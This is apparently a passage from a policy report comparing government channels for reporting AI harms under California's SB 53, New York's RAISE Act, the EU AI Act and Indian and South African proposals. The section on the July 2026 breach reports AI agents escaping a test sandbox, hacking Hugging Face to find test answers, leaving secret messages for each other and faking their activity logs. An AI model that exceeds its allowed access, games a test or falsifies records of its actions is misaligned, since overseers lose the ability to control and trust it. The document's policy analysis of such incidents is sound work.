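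Intermediaries could measure the effect in a trial by phoning a random half of the people who report a problem to tell them what happened to the report, and giving the other half only an acknowledgement. If 10% of people normally send a second report within a year and the calls raised that to 15%, the trial would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few advice offices would hear from 1,400 people in a year, so several would have to run the trial together. Everyone would still need to get any urgent safety advice straight away.

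## Government channels for reports from the public

If the cooperative near Kano sent the farmer's report to the app company and the model's developer, neither would have to answer. A government can require answers. A California law in effect since January 2026 creates an official channel where both the public and companies can report serious AI failures, but it is aimed at disasters, and almost none of the harms that ordinary people report would count.

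### Who may report in California

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES. According to CounselStack, a legal site that reproduces the reporting rules, the office's form must include:

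1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a "critical safety incident";
3. a short, plain description;
4. whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public may report but don't have to, and Cal OES promises them confidentiality on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

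Two of the four items are hard for an outsider to supply. A patient or farmer can give a date and describe what happened, but could not know how a company uses its models internally and would need to read the statute to explain why the event qualifies. Drug-safety forms leave that kind of judgment to experts.

The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. All the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised annual summary of only the incidents it has reviewed. If it reviewed no public reports, the summary could omit them all and still comply with the law. The rules do not require the office to state how many reports it received.

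### Which harms would count

The definitions that CounselStack reproduces list four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

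A catastrophic risk means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

| Harm | Why it probably falls outside |
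|---|---|
| A farmer gets ten times the right insecticide dose and falls ill | She was injured, but nobody had lost control of the model |
| The same advice injures 5,000 farmers (hypothetical) | Wrong advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct |
| A teenager dies by suicide after weeks of discussing it with ChatGPT | A death, but hard to describe as loss of control |
| A face check blocks a South African pensioner's grant | The software is not a frontier model, and the loss is financial |
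| An AI scribe falsely records that a patient takes illegal drugs | No death or bodily injury |
| A deepfake scam steals $5 million (hypothetical) | People run the scam, and the loss is far below $1 billion |

The third row is the most debatable. The definitions don't explain "loss of control", and a lawyer might argue that a company has lost control of its model if the model's safeguards weaken over a long conversation. The second row is more worrying, because the case wouldn't meet the definitions however many farmers were poisoned.

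The fourth kind of incident is the only one that can occur before anyone is hurt. It happens inside the developer's own systems, where employees could see it but the public could not. SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). The law's whistleblower chapter defines these incidents more broadly, according to Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107*. Its definition covers foundation models below the frontier threshold and includes theft of model weights that damages property, even if nobody is injured.

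### The breach that California did not have to hear about

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The models escaped from the closed test network and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. Hugging Face was the first to report the attack, writing about it publicly on 16 July.

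At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. Snow's conclusion is easy to support for three of the four kinds of incident, since nobody is known to have died or been injured and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion.

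The fourth is less clear. According to KQED, the law leaves out the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exception covers only tests designed to bring out deception against the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Mission Local reports that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception. The breach would then qualify if it showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the developer judges first. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

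OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier and stricter bill, asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing. Its proposed trigger, quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), is conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" would bring in some hazards as well as incidents. In September, the state asked officials for advice on adding a range of loss-of-control incidents to the law's definition (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). Their recommendations, announced on 18 November, include wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The Legislature would have to act for the recommendations to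 take effect.

These changes would probably have caught the Hugging Face breach. They would not help the farmer, because they concern models that escape control, and her model did its intended task poorly.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments from March aligned it with California's law, so nearly all the harms in the table would fall outside it too. Developers will have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. The state opened a RAISE Portal on 10 November, but the blog Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes it as a place for large developers to register and says their incident reports will be exempt from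 the public records law.

Another New York channel is open to more people. In September, state attorney general Letitia James urged AI workers to report unsafe conduct in confidence (Laguerre, 2026, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*). Her whistleblower portal accepts anonymous complaints from employees "and others with information" about possible violations, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). A user could therefore file a complaint, but would need some reason to think a company had broken the law, and a chatbot's wrong answer is seldom evidence of that.

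The EU's AI Act covers many more harms. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report any "serious incident" to a national regulator, normally within 15 days of establishing a likely link to the system, or within 10 days if someone has died. A serious incident can be a single death or serious injury, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

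That last category could matter to welfare claimants, because the Act lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or revoke benefits. Its high-risk biometric category excludes ordinary identity checks, so a regulator would have to decide whether a face check like South Africa's was part of the decision on a grant or only confirmed who was applying. A general chatbot that gives farming advice isn't on the high-risk list, but its developer may separately have to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office if the model is among the most powerful.

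Article 73 formally applies from 2 August 2026, but it depends on rules for high-risk systems that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone. The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 will probably produce few reports until then.

People affected by an AI system can't file reports under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, but Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act complain to a national regulator. In November 2025, the AI Office also opened an online tool that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, but it is meant for people with a professional connection to a model's developer.

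| Channel | Who may use it | Can an ordinary affected person use it? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 portal | Frontier developers and the public | Yes, but the office need not read the report |
| New York's RAISE Portal | Large frontier developers | No |
| New York attorney general's portal | AI workers and others with information | Yes, if they know of a possible violation |
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | No |
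| EU, Article 85 | Anyone | Yes, if they suspect a breach of the Act |
| EU AI Office's tool | Insiders at model developers | No |

### Proposals in India and South Africa

India's plans come closer to a general register of harm. In January 2025 a government subcommittee recommended a national database of AI incidents. Public bodies that deploy AI would report first, and private companies would join voluntarily. The subcommittee advised against using the database to punish those who reported. The IT ministry's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 also recommended a database, but they aren't law, so they don't require companies to report or entitle citizens to a reply.

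India already has a compulsory channel for part of the problem. Since 2022 organisations have had to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, to the national computer emergency team within six hours. Agarwal and Nene, who compared the public incident databases, found that Indian telecoms law likewise covers security breaches and leaks of personal data, but not an AI system that treats some customers unfairly or slowly gets worse. They proposed making reports of high-risk failures compulsory and having an existing agency collect them, which would be cheaper than setting up a new one.

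They have also proposed a standard schema, a fixed list of fields and categories for each incident, which would let analysts compare reports from different ministries. The telecoms department's engineering centre has drawn up one for telecoms and other critical digital infrastructure. A discussion paper from the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university, covers incident reporting in India more generally.

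But a schema can only organise reports that people make. India already runs a free phone line that gives farmers advice in their own languages. If its staff took a few seconds to ask callers with damaged crops whether an app had recommended the treatment, and recorded the answer under the schema, farmers could make usable reports without knowing that a reporting scheme existed.

In April 2026, South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for comment that proposed an AI ombudsperson, an official who would take complaints about AI. People who had lost grants after a failed face check would have been obvious users. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft the same month because its references included articles that did not exist, apparently generated by an AI tool.

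### The case for combining channels

The public learned of the 2026 break-ins in several ways, none of them a compulsory report, which is the best argument for having several channels. Hugging Face announced the attack on its own systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta voluntarily disclosed others. According to Mission Local, Reuters tied OpenAI to a further incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website.

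Compulsory reports are still necessary because a company may otherwise not disclose a failure that no outsider has noticed. A duty to report can also cover how many people are exposed to a system, which outsiders can seldom measure. Voluntary, confidential reports suit professionals who are reluctant to admit a mistake. American pilots can report to a program that NASA has run since 1976, and those who do so within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. Reports from the public cover what happens after a conversation with an AI system ends, or to people who took no part in it.

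Regulators could also check companies' reports against the public's. If 50 people in one district report the same wrong dose and the company has filed nothing, the regulator can ask the company about it. The overlap between the two sets of reports could give a rough estimate of unreported harms, as it did in Guatemala, provided the company hadn't learned of its incidents from the public's complaints.

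Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive not to report, and recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, with strong rules on conflicts of interest. They also point out that disclosures will be unreliable without standards for AI incidents, and that no such standards exist.

### Cost, false reports and duplication

A small office could read much more than SB 53 requires. If it received 2,000 public reports a year and each took half an hour to read, reading them all would take 1,000 hours, less than one person's working year. If 20 of those reports described something serious, a random tenth of the reports would take 100 hours to read and would have an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20.

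Reading every report would take far more staff at the US consumer finance bureau, where half an hour on each of its 6.6 million complaints in 2025 would occupy about 2,000 people full time. It is therefore reasonable to let an office ignore some reports, but California gives its office too much freedom to do so. The office could be required to read every report of a death or serious injury, plus a random sample of the others. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, lists the triage of incident information among the choices California still has to make well, so there may be time to change this.

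False reports are a smaller problem for an office that treats reports as leads to investigate than for one that publishes totals. A competitor who sends 300 invented complaints can waste 150 hours of staff time, but can't prove a fault with complaints alone if engineers can't reproduce it. Counting only reviewed incidents in the annual summary gives some protection against inflated totals. Publishing the number of reports received alongside the numbers reviewed and confirmed would keep that protection and also show how many reports the office has left unreviewed.

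Duplicate reporting mostly burdens companies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the incident-reporting rules for frontier AI that California, New York and Illinois have enacted, under which a company could have to report one failure on several forms with different deadlines. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by letting Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard, if one is adopted. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Members of the public instead have trouble finding the one office that accepts their complaint, and FLARE-AI could help if governments agreed to receive its reports.

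### Reaching a developer abroad

In most countries, the hardest objection to requiring incident reports is that the developers are based abroad. Nigeria could copy California's SB 53, but an American company with no Nigerian office or staff might ignore it, and blocking the company's models would also hurt the people who rely on them. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. Most of those governments have far less leverage than California, where many of the leading developers are based.

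Governments have power over deployers. The app company near Kano is local, and so are the banks, hospitals and ministries that buy foreign models. A government could require them to accept complaints from anyone affected, record which model and version they use, and forward confirmed faults to the developer. It could also make these terms a condition of its own contracts without passing a new law. South Africa's face checks on grants show how powerful a funding condition can be.

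A duty to forward reports would still fail where the deployer is an individual running a downloaded model with no contract with anyone. It also wouldn't let deployers compel the developer to fix the faults they report. Deployers can switch to another model, though, and a developer would notice if a government that buys for a whole health service threatened to do so.
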